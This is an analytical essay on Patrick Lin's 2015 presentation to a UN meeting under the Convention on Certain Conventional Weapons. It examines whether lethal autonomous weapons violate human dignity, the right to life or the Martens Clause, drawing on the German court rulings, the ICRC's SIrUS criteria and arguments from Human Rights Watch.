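# Patrick Lin's 2015 UN presentation on autonomous weapons, human dignity and the Martens Clause

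## The 2015 Geneva meeting and Patrick Lin's part in it

On 16 April 2015 the philosopher Patrick Lin gave a short talk to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Some critics wanted a ban because, they argued, killing by machine violates the right to life, human dignity and the Martens Clause, a treaty provision of 1899 that appeals to "the laws of humanity". In *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, Lin (2015) found these ideas reasonable but thought they needed more work before they could support "something as serious as banning an important dual-use technology", meaning one with civilian as well as military uses. He did not oppose a ban itself.

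### The treaty and the meeting

Lin spoke at a meeting held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states adopted in 1980. The main treaty holds the general rules, and the actual bans and restrictions are in protocols that the parties can add over time. In April 2015 the CCW had 120 parties and five protocols, all aimed at weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015). One of the five, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, banned a weapon before any army had fielded it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, wants autonomous weapons banned in advance in the same way, and its *2015 CCW meeting on killer robots* (2015) offered the laser protocol as a precedent. But the CCW works by consensus,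 so a single objecting state can block a decision, as Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief until 2015, pointed out in an essay for the Carnegie Council.

The subject of autonomous weapons came to the CCW from the UN Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the council. He devoted his 2013 annual report to "lethal autonomous robotics and the protection of life" and asked states for a moratorium. States first discussed the subject in an international forum when he presented the report on 30 May 2013, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) by the British campaign group Article 36. Heyns defined the weapons as systems that, once activated, "could select and engage targets without further human intervention",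 according to UN Geneva's summary (2013). Delegations in Geneva were still using nearly the same definition in 2015.

In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus to take up the subject themselves, under the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. A first informal meeting of experts took place on 13–16 May 2014, with 87 countries present. Human Rights Watch (2014) told that meeting that fully autonomous weapons threatened to contravene "both prongs" of the Martens Clause, humanity and public conscience. In November 2014 the parties agreed to hold a second meeting, which Lin addressed. Heyns had earlier raised the subject in another forum as a matter of the right to life, whereas the CCW exists to deal with what weapons do in war, and the question that Lin received combined the two.

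The second meeting ran from 13 to 17 April 2015 and had very little power. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, its mandate was "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The chair would then submit a report "under his or her own responsibility", so the report would not bind any government. Delegates could not negotiate a treaty or issue recommendations. The parties added the option of recommendations only for the third meeting, in April 2016, whose mandate UNODA also gives. The CCW's annual meeting on 13 November 2015 would decide whether the talks continued.

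Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's own account of the week, counted 90 countries in attendance: 76 parties to the treaty, one that had signed without ratifying, and 13 outside it. About 50 campaigners also came. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the meeting and asked ambassadors from eight other countries to run the thematic sessions. Thirty invited speakers opened the discussions. Delegates began with the technology and the military case for it, then discussed the characteristics of the weapons and "meaningful human control" (the idea that a human must stay in real control of each use of force, though there was no generally accepted definition). They turned to the law of war on Wednesday afternoon, what the programme called "overarching issues" on Thursday, and transparency and next steps on Friday.

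### Thursday morning, 16 April

Ambassador Marta Maurás of Chile chaired the first of Thursday's two sessions, on human rights and ethics. Chile had submitted a paper on these subjects, one of the handful from governments listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* (2015). Maurás let the Holy See and Cuba make statements before turning to four speakers.

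Heyns spoke first and argued that people keep a right to dignity even when the law of war allows an army to target them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch then discussed the implications of autonomous weapons for the right to life, the right to a remedy and dignity. Lin was listed third. The last speaker, Karolina Zawieska of the Industrial Research Institute for Automation and Measurements in Poland, discussed the habit of describing machines in human terms and the need to distinguish "human" from "human-like". Lin gave a similar warning in his talk.

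The panel leaned towards restricting autonomous weapons. Heyns had been calling for a moratorium for two years, and Docherty's organisation had helped to found the campaign for a ban. According to the campaign's preview of the week, Docherty would cover the right to life, the principle of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, nearly the same topics that Lin had been asked to cover. Delegates therefore heard the same few concepts twice in one morning, first from Docherty, an advocate who relied on them, and then from Lin, a philosopher who examined how strong an argument they could support. Fourteen states spoke in the session, counting the two early statements, as did the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another co-founder of the campaign.

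### Who Lin was, and what he was asked

Lin was an associate professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo, where he directed the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. He was the lead editor of *Robot Ethics*, a 2012 collection from MIT Press. According to the biography attached to his text, he had briefed the US Department of Defense, the CIA, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Google, among others, on AI. He also sat on an expert group on the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), but he told the meeting that he was speaking for himself and not necessarily for UNIDIR.

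Lin adapted his talk into a Defense One essay, *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* He wrote there that Biontino had invited him, and that he was to consider whether a weapon that makes "kill-decisions without human intervention" violates a right to life or offends the laws of humanity that the Martens Clause protects.

In 2015 the most common objection to autonomous weapons was that software could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Lin set this objection aside because better engineering might one day overcome it. He considered instead a weapon that aims only at lawful targets and hits them. Some people think that even this weapon wrongs the people it kills. If they are right, better technology will not solve the problem, which is why Lin called this the "more persistent and principled challenge".

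### The Martens Clause

The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a jurist who represented Russia at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates there were writing the first general code for war on land and could not agree on the rights of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Large military powers wanted to treat these civilians as criminals, but smaller countries, especially Belgium, refused to give up their people's right to resist. Martens proposed a declaration to cover whatever the code left out, and the conference put it in the preamble to the convention.

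Under the declaration, in the English text that went before the U.S. Congress, people in cases not covered by the regulations remain protected by the principles of international law until states issue a more complete code. Those principles come from the usages of nations, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. The absence of a written rule does not leave a matter to "the arbitrary judgment of the military Commanders". The delegates added that they had especially in mind the two articles that define who may lawfully fight. The clause therefore began as a safeguard for people under occupation and did not mention any weapon.

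States have repeated the Martens Clause ever since, with small changes. The second Hague conference reworded it in 1907, in a text that the National Security Archive reproduces. In 1977 the clause moved from a preamble into the body of a treaty, as Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main modern agreement on the conduct of international wars. In 1980 the drafters of the CCW put it in their own preamble, so the delegates Lin addressed were working under a treaty that contains it.

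| Treaty | Who remains protected | Where the principles come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention, 1899 | "populations and belligerents" | usages between civilized nations; "the laws of humanity"; "the requirements of the public conscience" |
| Hague Convention, 1907 | "the inhabitants and the belligerents" | usages among civilized peoples; "the laws of humanity"; the "dictates" of the public conscience |
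| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | "civilians and combatants" | "established custom"; "the principles of humanity"; "the dictates of public conscience" |
| CCW preamble, 1980 | "the civilian population and the combatants" | the same as in 1977 |

Lin quoted the 1899 wording but paraphrased it loosely, telling the meeting, in effect, that the clause requires armed conflict to respect humanity and the public conscience. This omits custom, the first of the three sources, and the condition that the clause applies to cases for which no treaty rule exists. The omissions may matter little for a philosopher's purposes, but lawyers' disagreements about the clause are largely about that condition.

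### What a right to life can mean in war

The other half of Lin's question concerns the right to life. Human rights law does not forbid all killing, and armies often kill people lawfully. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids *arbitrary* killing, and what counts as arbitrary depends on the setting. A police officer may shoot to kill only as a last resort, to protect life. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right to life continues in wartime but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. The U.S. Delegation (2015) drew a similar line in Lin's session, saying that human rights law governs policing and border control, while the law of war governs "primarily" in armed conflict.

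Under the law of war, only soldiers may kill enemy soldiers without committing murder, and if the enemy captures them, it may not put them on trial merely for having fought. In exchange, the enemy may lawfully attack them even when they are asleep in barracks or driving a supply truck, until they surrender, are captured, or are too badly hurt to fight on. Nobody may target civilians unless those civilians take a direct part in the fighting, though an attack on a military target that also kills civilians can be lawful if their expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain.

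In *Defense One*, Lin wrote that if combatants are liable to be killed at any time, it is "unclear that there's a right to life at all." He thought they still had a right not to be killed "arbitrarily, unaccountably, or otherwise inhumanely". "Arbitrarily" is the lawyers' term. The other two adverbs set stricter standards than the treaty, and Lin spends much of the talk examining whether a machine could meet them.

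### What survives of the talk

The meeting was not webcast, so the best evidence of what Lin said is his prepared text, which runs to seven pages including a summary and a biography. He last updated it on 6 April 2015, ten days before he spoke, and seems to have written it without knowing the details of the day. For instance, it opens by thanking "Mr. Chairman", although Maurás was in the chair. He may well have changed other things as he spoke. According to a press report excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Rise of robotic killing machines has a cautious world talking*, he said that war and all its weapons are terrible, "but some are more terrible than others". The prepared text makes the same point in different words and at greater length.

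Two other records are a file of Lin's presentation on the UN's Geneva website, which Wareham's report links to, and the *Defense One* essay. The essay came out within days, and a copy on another site is dated 21 April 2015. It follows the prepared text closely, often sentence for sentence, but with some changes. "Many soldiers are openly racist and nationalistic" became "some soldiers". A remark that computers are incapable of "understanding or emotions" became the much narrower "understanding our emotions", which could be an editor's slip. Where the two differ, the prepared text is the better guide to what the delegates heard.

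Second-hand accounts of the talk give little detail. Wareham wrote one sentence about it, and Acheson (2015), in *Rights and responsibilities of humanity*, an editorial on the session published the next day, discussed Heyns and Docherty but did not mention Lin. The blurb on Stanford's posting of Lin's testimony misleadingly attributes to him the observation that the taking of life by machines violates a right to dignity. In the text, Lin attributes this claim to critics and spends several paragraphs questioning it.

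The prepared text has four parts. In the first, Lin recasts the right to life as a right to human dignity, divides dignity into accountability, remedy and respect, and asks whether a weapon could satisfy each. He then turns to Germany, whose constitution puts dignity first, and to two laws that German courts struck down, one on shooting down hijacked aircraft and one on bugging private homes. The third part discusses the Martens Clause, the charge that autonomous weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, and the use of opinion surveys to measure the public conscience. In the last part, he warns that without sharper definitions the appeal to these principles is reduced to a "yuck" factor, and that states' decisions about weapons may also affect cyberweapons and self-driving cars.

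## The right to life recast as a right to human dignity

Lin suggested that the critics were defending something better described as a right to dignity than a right to life, since armies may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. A person can forfeit the right to life, or a stronger claim can override it, but other people still have obligations to that person. Lin's example was the death penalty. Even where the law allows an execution, a civilized society expects it to be humane.

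Lin admitted that nobody agrees on what dignity is, and many affronts to it are legal. People lie and commit adultery, and travellers let airport staff search them like criminal suspects in exchange for safety. In *Defense One*, he also listed going to the toilet and having sex. So proving that death by machine is undignified would not be enough to show that states should forbid it. The case for a ban needs a stronger kind of dignity, one that a state may not trade away for security.

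Lin said that critics of autonomous weapons take dignity to require accountability, remedy and respect, and that they attribute the absence of all three to a lack of human control. If no person controls the choice of target, it is unclear who is accountable for a wrongful killing. If nobody is accountable, the victim's family has nobody to claim compensation from. Critics also argue that a decision to kill requires a kind of reflection that machines are incapable of.

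### Accountability and remedy

Lin said a state could address accountability by stipulating in advance that a particular party, such as the commanding officer, is responsible for whatever the weapon does. He conceded that this might be unfair to that party, but accountability "at least would be solved", and the victims would have someone to seek a remedy from.

Docherty had already given reasons to doubt this in her 2014 Human Rights Watch report, *Shaking the Foundations*. She started from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which obliges states to ensure an effective remedy for anyone whose rights are violated. For serious violations, this means prosecution as well as reparations. She then considered whom a court might blame. A commander answers for subordinates' crimes only if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them, and he may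 be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. Programmers and manufacturers may not foresee it either, and American law shields defence contractors from most suits over the weapons they build. Punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Docherty (2014) accepted in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*, though, that a person who sets out to commit a crime with the weapon could presumably be held criminally responsible.

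Lin's proposal seems to solve about half of this problem. A state could promise to pay for the wrongful deaths its weapons cause, because compensation does not depend on fault, but punishment does. According to Acheson's report, Docherty told the Thursday session that without accountability there would be "no retribution for victims, no social condemnation of the responsible party". An officer imprisoned for something he could not have foreseen is a scapegoat, and it is hard to see how his sentence would give a family retribution. In Lin's favour, an officer who knew he would carry the blame would have a good reason not to deploy a weapon he could not predict. Human Rights Watch warned that officers might use the weapons more recklessly if the blame fell on the manufacturer instead.

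Accountability and remedy apply to unlawful killings, but Lin had set out to consider a weapon that hits only lawful targets. When such a weapon works, there is no violation to prosecute or compensate. Like the engineering objections that Lin set aside, these two demands matter less as errors become rarer, and only the demand for respect could be a reason to condemn a weapon that never makes a mistake.

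### Respect, and why nobody asks it of a bullet

Lin called respect the harder requirement for the weapons to meet, because computers are incapable of "understanding or emotions". But he doubted that it was a real requirement. He said that few soldiers think about the hopes and fears of the person they are shooting at, that at most they check that the target is legal, and that many act out of hatred. He offered no evidence for this, and he weakened the claim in the *Defense One* essay by changing "many" racist soldiers to "some". By contrast, Human Rights Watch cited studies of soldiers that found "an intense resistance" to killing other people.

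Lin accepted that a soldier can act for the right reasons, even if he seldom does, whereas a robot cannot act for any reasons at all. But he thought this weakened the critics' case, because it makes little sense to hold a weapon to a standard based on a capacity for moral respect that it lacks. Bullets and guided missiles are legal, and nobody demands that they be considerate before they strike. Nobody demands this of dogs in war either, although dogs are conscious and come closer to human thought than machines do. In the essay he added that the critics' complaint is "less a technology failure than it is a category mistake", like asking how much a number weighs.

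Nobody expects a bullet to respect human dignity, because the person who aims it can be expected to. An autonomous weapon takes over part of what that person used to do. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, wrote that earlier military revolutions gave the warrior more powerful weapons, but that "the weapon may now become the warrior". Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) makes a related distinction between the fear of hitting the wrong people and concern about "how and why a person is made the object of attack", in which a bullet plays no part.

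So the analogy works against only one version of the objection. Human Rights Watch complained that machines can comprehend neither the value of a life nor the significance of its loss, and Lin can fairly answer that bullets cannot either. But that answer does not meet Heyns's demand that a human being choose the target, because a person aims the bullet. The missile example has the same problem as long as a person picks its target. A dog off its leash is a closer comparison because it can pick out a person by itself, but armies do not let dogs decide whom to kill.

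Lin's second answer deals with Heyns's demand more directly. If killing does require moral reflection, the people who design and program the weapon could do the reflecting, along with the political leaders who authorize its use. They would have far more time for it than a frightened soldier has, though Lin granted that this is easier to say than to enforce. But they can only think about a type of target, such as the crew of a tank or anyone carrying a rifle in a certain area, and not about the particular person who will die.

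The argument therefore depends largely on whether respect requires attention to the individual. Armies do not seem to think it does, since gunners shell map coordinates without knowing who is there. Article 36 discusses "signature strikes", in which drone operators attack groups of unidentified men who fit a pattern associated with terrorism. A critic can consistently say that these practices are wrong too. But the objection is then to impersonal killing in general, and a ban on autonomous weapons would address only a small part of it.

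### Heyns on mercy and on the people who use the weapon

Heyns had a more practical reason for wanting a person involved. According to Acheson, he told the session that a commander may call off even a lawful attack for moral reasons, and that this option would probably disappear with an autonomous weapon. An enemy soldier has no legal right to such mercy but sometimes receives it. Lin's remarks about thoughtless soldiers do not refute this argument, which requires only that restraint be possible, as Lin conceded. In a passage of his 2013 report that Human Rights Watch quotes, Heyns objected to losing the moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", so he did not expect it before every shot.

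Heyns acknowledged that the freedom that lets a soldier show mercy also lets him take revenge. He accepted that machines might avoid atrocities that people commit out of fear, fatigue or anger, and he called human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low". He still argued that states should forbid full autonomy even if the machines came to surpass humans at targeting and could save many lives. His argument relies heavily on dignity, a concept that remains unsettled, and Canada's delegation asked in the session about the dignity of the people whom the weapons might save.

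Heyns also thought that autonomous weapons threaten the dignity of the side that uses them. He asked whether people who deploy a machine that determines when and against whom to use force are still moral agents. Lin did not discuss this argument, and the bullet analogy does not answer it, because the argument concerns the person who would otherwise have pulled the trigger. But the argument uses "dignity" in a different sense, closer to responsibility for one's own acts. Lin's remark about airport searches also suggests an objection. If people may give up some of their own dignity for security, an army could say that it has done the same.

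### The two German judgments

Lin cited Germany to show that it is "not absurd" to put dignity above security. The first article of its constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable. The second protects life, but allows parliament to limit that protection by statute.

Lin's first case began with a law of January 2005 on hijacked aircraft. Parliament had in mind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a stolen plane circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The law allowed the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use to destroy human lives, if nothing else would stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), partly because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief.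 The court also held that killing the passengers to save others would violate their dignity, because the state would be treating them as "mere objects".

Lin gave the correct dates and got most of the court's reasoning right. He said that the law treated passengers as if they were part of the aircraft, and the judges did reject a similar argument, that hostages on board had become part of the weapon. He also said that the law treated people as "numbers or statistics", but this seems to be his own interpretation, since the court's abridged English translation contains no such language. In the closest passage, the court holds that passengers with only minutes to live keep the same protection as anyone else.

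Lin left out the court's holding that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would not violate anyone's dignity. The judges reasoned that the attackers had chosen their course and could abandon it at any time, so the state respected them as responsible people by holding them to the consequences. The court still struck the law down entirely, because parliament had lacked the power to pass it. The holding on attackers is the more important half of the ruling for the debate on autonomous weapons, because the hard case in that debate is a combatant whom an army may lawfully kill.

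Such a combatant looks more like the hijacker than the passenger, because he belongs to a force that is fighting and can usually save himself by surrendering. The resemblance is imperfect, since a conscript did not choose the war and a soldier asleep in barracks is not attacking anybody. If the weapon could not recognize a surrender, the soldier's position would be closer to that of the passengers, whom the court described as "defenceless and helpless". Lin was not asking about such a weapon, however, because one that fires on soldiers who have surrendered is hitting unlawful targets. Civilians near a military target resemble the passengers much more, but the law of war tolerates some of their deaths whatever the weapon, and the court said it was judging operations "outside of a state of war".

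The ruling is also hard to use against autonomous weapons because it concerned a decision that a human would have made. Only the defence minister, or the minister's authorized deputy, could have ordered the shot, and the court still found a violation of dignity. The violation lay in what the state would do to the passengers and why, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the absence of a human decision would itself violate dignity.

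Lin's second case concerned the bugging of homes, and his account of it is less accurate. He dated the law to 1999, but parliament amended the constitution to permit such surveillance in March 1998 and passed the law that May, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004). One of the two complaints has a 1999 case number, which may explain the error. Lin also said that the courts struck down the law because people should be free to talk at home without fear of surveillance, but the court upheld the constitutional amendment and found only some provisions of the criminal procedure code incompatible with the constitution. It required parliament to correct the law by June 2005, according to DW's *German Eavesdropping Law Unconstitutional* (2004).

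The judges said that not all bugging of homes violates dignity. They protected a "core of private life", which includes a suspect's intimate conversations with close family but not conversations about specific crimes, even at home. The police must stop listening when they reach this core and delete what they have recorded. Its protection is absolute, so the state may not weigh it against security, however serious the crime. This supports Lin's general point better than his own summary did.

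Lin doubted that autonomous weapons raise the concerns behind these cases, since they do not sacrifice innocent people to save others or spy on anyone's home. He saw one possible link, which is that a computer sorts what is in front of it into targets and non-targets, and so perhaps treats people as objects. It may be even worse, he said, since a computer handles only 1s and 0s, and "Germany already prohibits treating people as numbers." In *Defense One* he softened this, writing that civilized society can prohibit treating people as numbers, as German law has reasonably done.

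Even the softer version reads too much into the judgments. A hospital's computer also stores patients as numbers, and few people would think this insults them. The German court asked how the state treats a person, and it set a fairly high bar for finding a violation. In the 2004 judgment it held that the police do not violate a suspect's dignity merely by targeting him, but do so when their methods call into question his "quality as a conscious subject". A critic of autonomous weapons could try to argue that killing by algorithm does this, but would need a reason other than the weapon's representation of people in binary code.

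### Philosophers for and against

Several writers have tried to supply it, mostly by borrowing from Immanuel Kant, who held that rational beings have a worth beyond price and that nobody may treat them merely as things. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argue that programming a robot to kill a human treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". Heyns wrote that "death by algorithm" treats people like pests. The philosopher Peter Asaro concludes that the world must prohibit these weapons to preserve human morality and dignity.

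Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes all of them in an essay for the ICRC's law and policy blog and finds the reasoning incomplete. On Kant's view, dignity rests on our capacity to govern ourselves by moral principles, and modern versions often speak of our ability to make our own choices. Being killed against one's will destroys that ability whether the weapon is a rifle or a robot, and Pop found no explanation of why being killed by the robot is worse.

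Pop then considers the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's theory that dignity is a high rank, like a noble's, that all humans share. Being killed by something of lower rank would then be an insult. Pop objects that animals and even bacteria would also violate our dignity when they kill us, which seems wrong. This objection is weaker than her first, because a government that sends a machine to kill people has chosen to treat them that way, and the insult could lie in that choice. No one makes such a choice when bacteria kill someone. Pop advises leaving dignity out of the debate until people agree on what it means, whereas Lin asked only for more work on it.

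The roboticist Amanda Sharkey (2018) takes a position between the two camps. She accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons and technologies do too. She concludes that opponents should use several kinds of objection rather than rely on dignity alone. This seems right, because although people do lose the chance that someone will hold back when no human chooses the target, it is much harder to explain in terms of dignity why that loss is worse than the many other ways in which war disregards the individual.

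### A forecast from 2015

Lin said that computers' inability to understand would not change "in the foreseeable future". This forecast is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. He had chosen to discuss dignity because better engineering could not solve the problem, yet his treatment of respect relied on a limit of 2015 engineering. The forecast would also be unnecessary if asking a machine for respect were a "category mistake", as he added in the essay.

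The forecast is much less certain in 2026. Language models can now produce fluent text about grief, fear and the ethics of killing, including reasons for and against an attack. People disagree about whether this is understanding or a very good imitation of it, and about whether the difference would matter in a weapon. The *Defense One* essay's wording, that computers cannot understand "our emotions", is now harder to defend than the prepared text's, because software can often identify what a person is feeling, whether or not it feels anything itself.

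If machines came to understand moral reasons, Lin could no longer compare them to bullets, and it would be fair to expect respect from them. Human Rights Watch could no longer object that they cannot comprehend the value of a life. Heyns's 2013 objection that machines "lack morality and mortality" would still partly hold, because a machine with morality would still have no life of its own to risk when it killed.

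## The Martens Clause and whether autonomous weapons are evil in themselves

Lin called the Martens Clause's "laws of humanity" and public conscience "more elusive" than dignity, and said that his doubts about dignity applied to them equally. But he thought the clause added one idea, that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. Such a weapon is wrong however carefully an army uses it, and even if no treaty bans it. Lin's examples were poison, exploding bullets, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons.

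Critics want to count autonomous weapons among the weapons that are evil in themselves. Applied to all autonomous weapons, the charge is too broad, because warships already carry guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves, and few people think it evil to shoot down a missile. The charge makes more sense against machines that attack people. In a working paper for the CCW talks, the ICRC (2026) similarly recommends a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly".

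Lin granted that it would be "creepy to be hunted by a robot", but he wanted more than unease. A machine might shoot more cleanly than a human. Nobody calls it undignified when a human's messy shot destroys half of someone's face, so Lin asked why the machine's clean shot should be worse. He also warned against treating the machine as a person. Someone who pictures the robot as a cold-blooded killer has begun to judge it by a standard meant for people, which Lin thought should not apply to "mere tools".

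This is a strong challenge to the view that autonomous weapons are evil because of the injuries they cause. Poison, exploding bullets and blinding lasers are on Lin's list largely because of what they do to the body, whereas a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer fires it. A critic can still say that the evil is in how the decision to shoot is made, but that repeats the argument about respect, so calling the weapons *mala in se* adds no new reason to condemn them.

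### A weapon that is too accurate

Lin then suggested a reason of his own, that autonomous weapons might be so accurate they would kill a larger share of the people they hit than "humanitarian guidelines previously established" allow. He was referring to the ICRC's SIrUS Project, named after the "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" that the law of war forbids weapons to cause.

Robin Coupland, a surgeon at the ICRC, led the project because nobody had an objective way to tell which weapons break this rule. As Coupland (1998), in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*, explained, a group of experts used military publications and the ICRC's records of 26,636 wounded people to work out what ordinary bullets, shells and bombs do. They proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if its design foreseeably has any one of these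 effects:

- a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- the death of more than 25% of victims in the field, or of more than 5% of those who reach a hospital;
- wounds of grade 3, the most severe in the Red Cross classification;
- injuries for which there is no proven treatment.

The group set the hospital limit slightly above what the ICRC's surgeons had seen. Among patients admitted within 24 hours, 4.6% of those with bullet wounds died and 4.0% of those hit by fragments, compared with 18.6% of those with burns.

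To illustrate Lin's argument with invented numbers, suppose an autonomous gun hits 400 soldiers, and its software can aim either at the head and chest or at the legs.

| | Die in the field | Reach hospital | Die in hospital | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that the limits allow | 100 (25%) | 300 | 15 (5%) | 115 |
| Gun aims at head and chest | 240 (60%) | 160 | 8 (5%) | 248 |
| Gun aims at legs | 40 (10%) | 360 | 9 (2.5%) | 49 |

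The gun far exceeds the field limit with the first setting. With the second, it kills fewer people than the limits allow, although it is just as accurate and autonomous. The death rate therefore depends on where the software aims, and accuracy alone does not raise it.

A further difficulty is that the criteria cover only a weapon's design. Coupland gave the example of a sniper who aims at people's heads. More of the victims die, but he attributed this to how the sniper uses the rifle. Lin's argument therefore requires that where an autonomous weapon aims be part of its design. That is plausible if the manufacturer fixes the aim in the software, especially since Coupland's baseline was weapons that do not foreseeably hit a particular part of the body. If the commander chooses the aim before each mission, it seems to be a matter of use.

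Lin was also wrong to call the guidelines "established". The ICRC put the project to government experts at a meeting in Switzerland in January 2001, and McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, recalled that their greatest concern was legal. McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British Army, wrote that the criteria measured suffering but ignored military necessity, and so gave "only half the equation". Whether an injury is superfluous depends on what an army needs to achieve. Coupland had accepted this for anti-tank weapons, which he exempted from the mortality limits because anything able to destroy a tank is likely to kill many of its crew. Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002), in *New wars, new weapons?*, conceded that the experts had "not broadly accepted" the specific proposals. In its later guide to weapons reviews, the ICRC still tells governments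 to consider the likely death rate but sets no limit.

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 gives Lin's argument some support. In it, states condemned weapons that make the death of disabled men inevitable, and that principle still stands. A gun that killed everyone it hit might well violate it. But a remotely controlled gun with the same aiming software would violate it too, even if a human chose every target. A lawyer could also object without the Martens Clause, since Additional Protocol I already forbids unnecessary suffering. The argument could justify limits on how very precise weapons aim, but it does not show that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves.

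### A weapon with no life to defend

Lin also suggested that autonomous weapons might not need to kill at all. A soldier who only wounds an enemy risks being shot by him, and may kill to protect himself. A robot is not alive and has no moral duty to protect itself, so it can take that risk. If wounding a combatant is better than killing him, Lin said, it may be "superfluous and unnecessary" for the robot to shoot to kill.

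This seems right for self-defence. But armies also shoot to protect other soldiers, and a wounded man with a radio or a grenade can still endanger them, so a robot might have to kill him. The argument is strongest when the machine is alone with the enemy and has time to see whether he is still fighting.

A machine that wounds people on purpose could also break the rule against unnecessary suffering. According to the ICRC's *Unnecessary suffering*, the rule prohibits weapons that inevitably cause death or serious permanent disability. A gun programmed to destroy knees could therefore be unlawful even if it saved lives. Coupland had rejected a similar defence of blinding lasers, that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him, partly because ordinary weapons do not kill everyone they hit. Blinding should therefore be compared with the mixture of deaths and treatable wounds that ordinary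 weapons cause.

Even if Lin's suggestion works, it is an argument against lethal force rather than autonomy. It gives no reason to object to a robot that selects people and stuns them, which critics who oppose machines choosing human targets would still reject.

### Human Rights Watch's reading of the clause

Human Rights Watch has relied on the Martens Clause throughout the debate. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delivered at the first CCW meeting in 2014, Docherty said that the principles of humanity require compassion and an ability to protect people. She argued that robots cannot feel compassion and could not adequately protect civilians. She added that giving machines life-and-death decisions "shocks the conscience of many".

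The claim about protecting civilians does not apply to the weapon Lin had in mind, which hits only lawful targets. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues, however, that even a machine that could adequately protect human life could not respect human dignity. Lin had already answered that argument with his comparison to bullets.

Compassion is harder for Lin to dismiss, because Docherty valued it for a practical reason, as an emotional safeguard against killing. Removing such a safeguard can be a mistake even if it makes no sense to demand feelings from a tool. Whether removing it would lead to more deaths is partly an empirical question, since a machine would also lack the fear and anger that Heyns mentioned.

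The organization's case had changed little by 2025. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Wareham repeated the points about compassion and judgement and said that algorithms would treat "people as data sets". She also said that the clause "creates a legal obligation to take into account ethical concerns". Lin had discussed only what the clause means, and lawyers disagree about whether it obliges states to do anything.

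### What force the clause has in law

On the most modest reading, the clause is a reminder that a weapon no treaty bans may still be illegal under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. Britain took this view before the International Court of Justice in the case that led to its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch quotes Britain as saying that the clause "does not, on its own, establish their illegality" and that opponents of the weapons had to find a customary rule against them.

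Other lawyers treat humanity and public conscience as legal standards in their own right, so that a weapon contrary to either is unlawful even if no other rule forbids it. The ICRC's guide to weapons reviews supports this reading for weapons that existing rules do not cover. The American tribunal at Nuremberg also gave it some support in its 1948 judgment in the Krupp arms company case, when it described the clause as "much more than a pious declaration" and called its principles a "legal yardstick".

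Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge and scholar, took a position in between. He thought the principles cannot outlaw anything by themselves but should guide how lawyers interpret other rules. When a rule of war is unclear, lawyers should choose the meaning that best fits humanity and the public conscience.

Human Rights Watch objects that the British reading makes two of the clause's three sources, humanity and conscience, redundant, because they would only repeat what custom already forbids. This is a reasonable point about the text, but diplomats sometimes add solemn words without intending a new rule, and the clause began as a compromise to rescue a conference.

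In its 1996 opinion, the court said that the clause's continuing applicability was "not to be doubted" and that the clause had proved "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". It also held that the clause is part of customary law. But the judges did not say how the clause makes a particular weapon illegal, and they could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival is at stake. If the clause could not settle that question, it is unlikely to outlaw an autonomous gun that fires ordinary bullets at lawful targets.

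Lawyers also disagree about whether autonomous weapons are a case "not covered" by treaties. Human Rights Watch says they are, because existing law applies to them only in general terms. Some critics reply that the general rules, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, are adequate.

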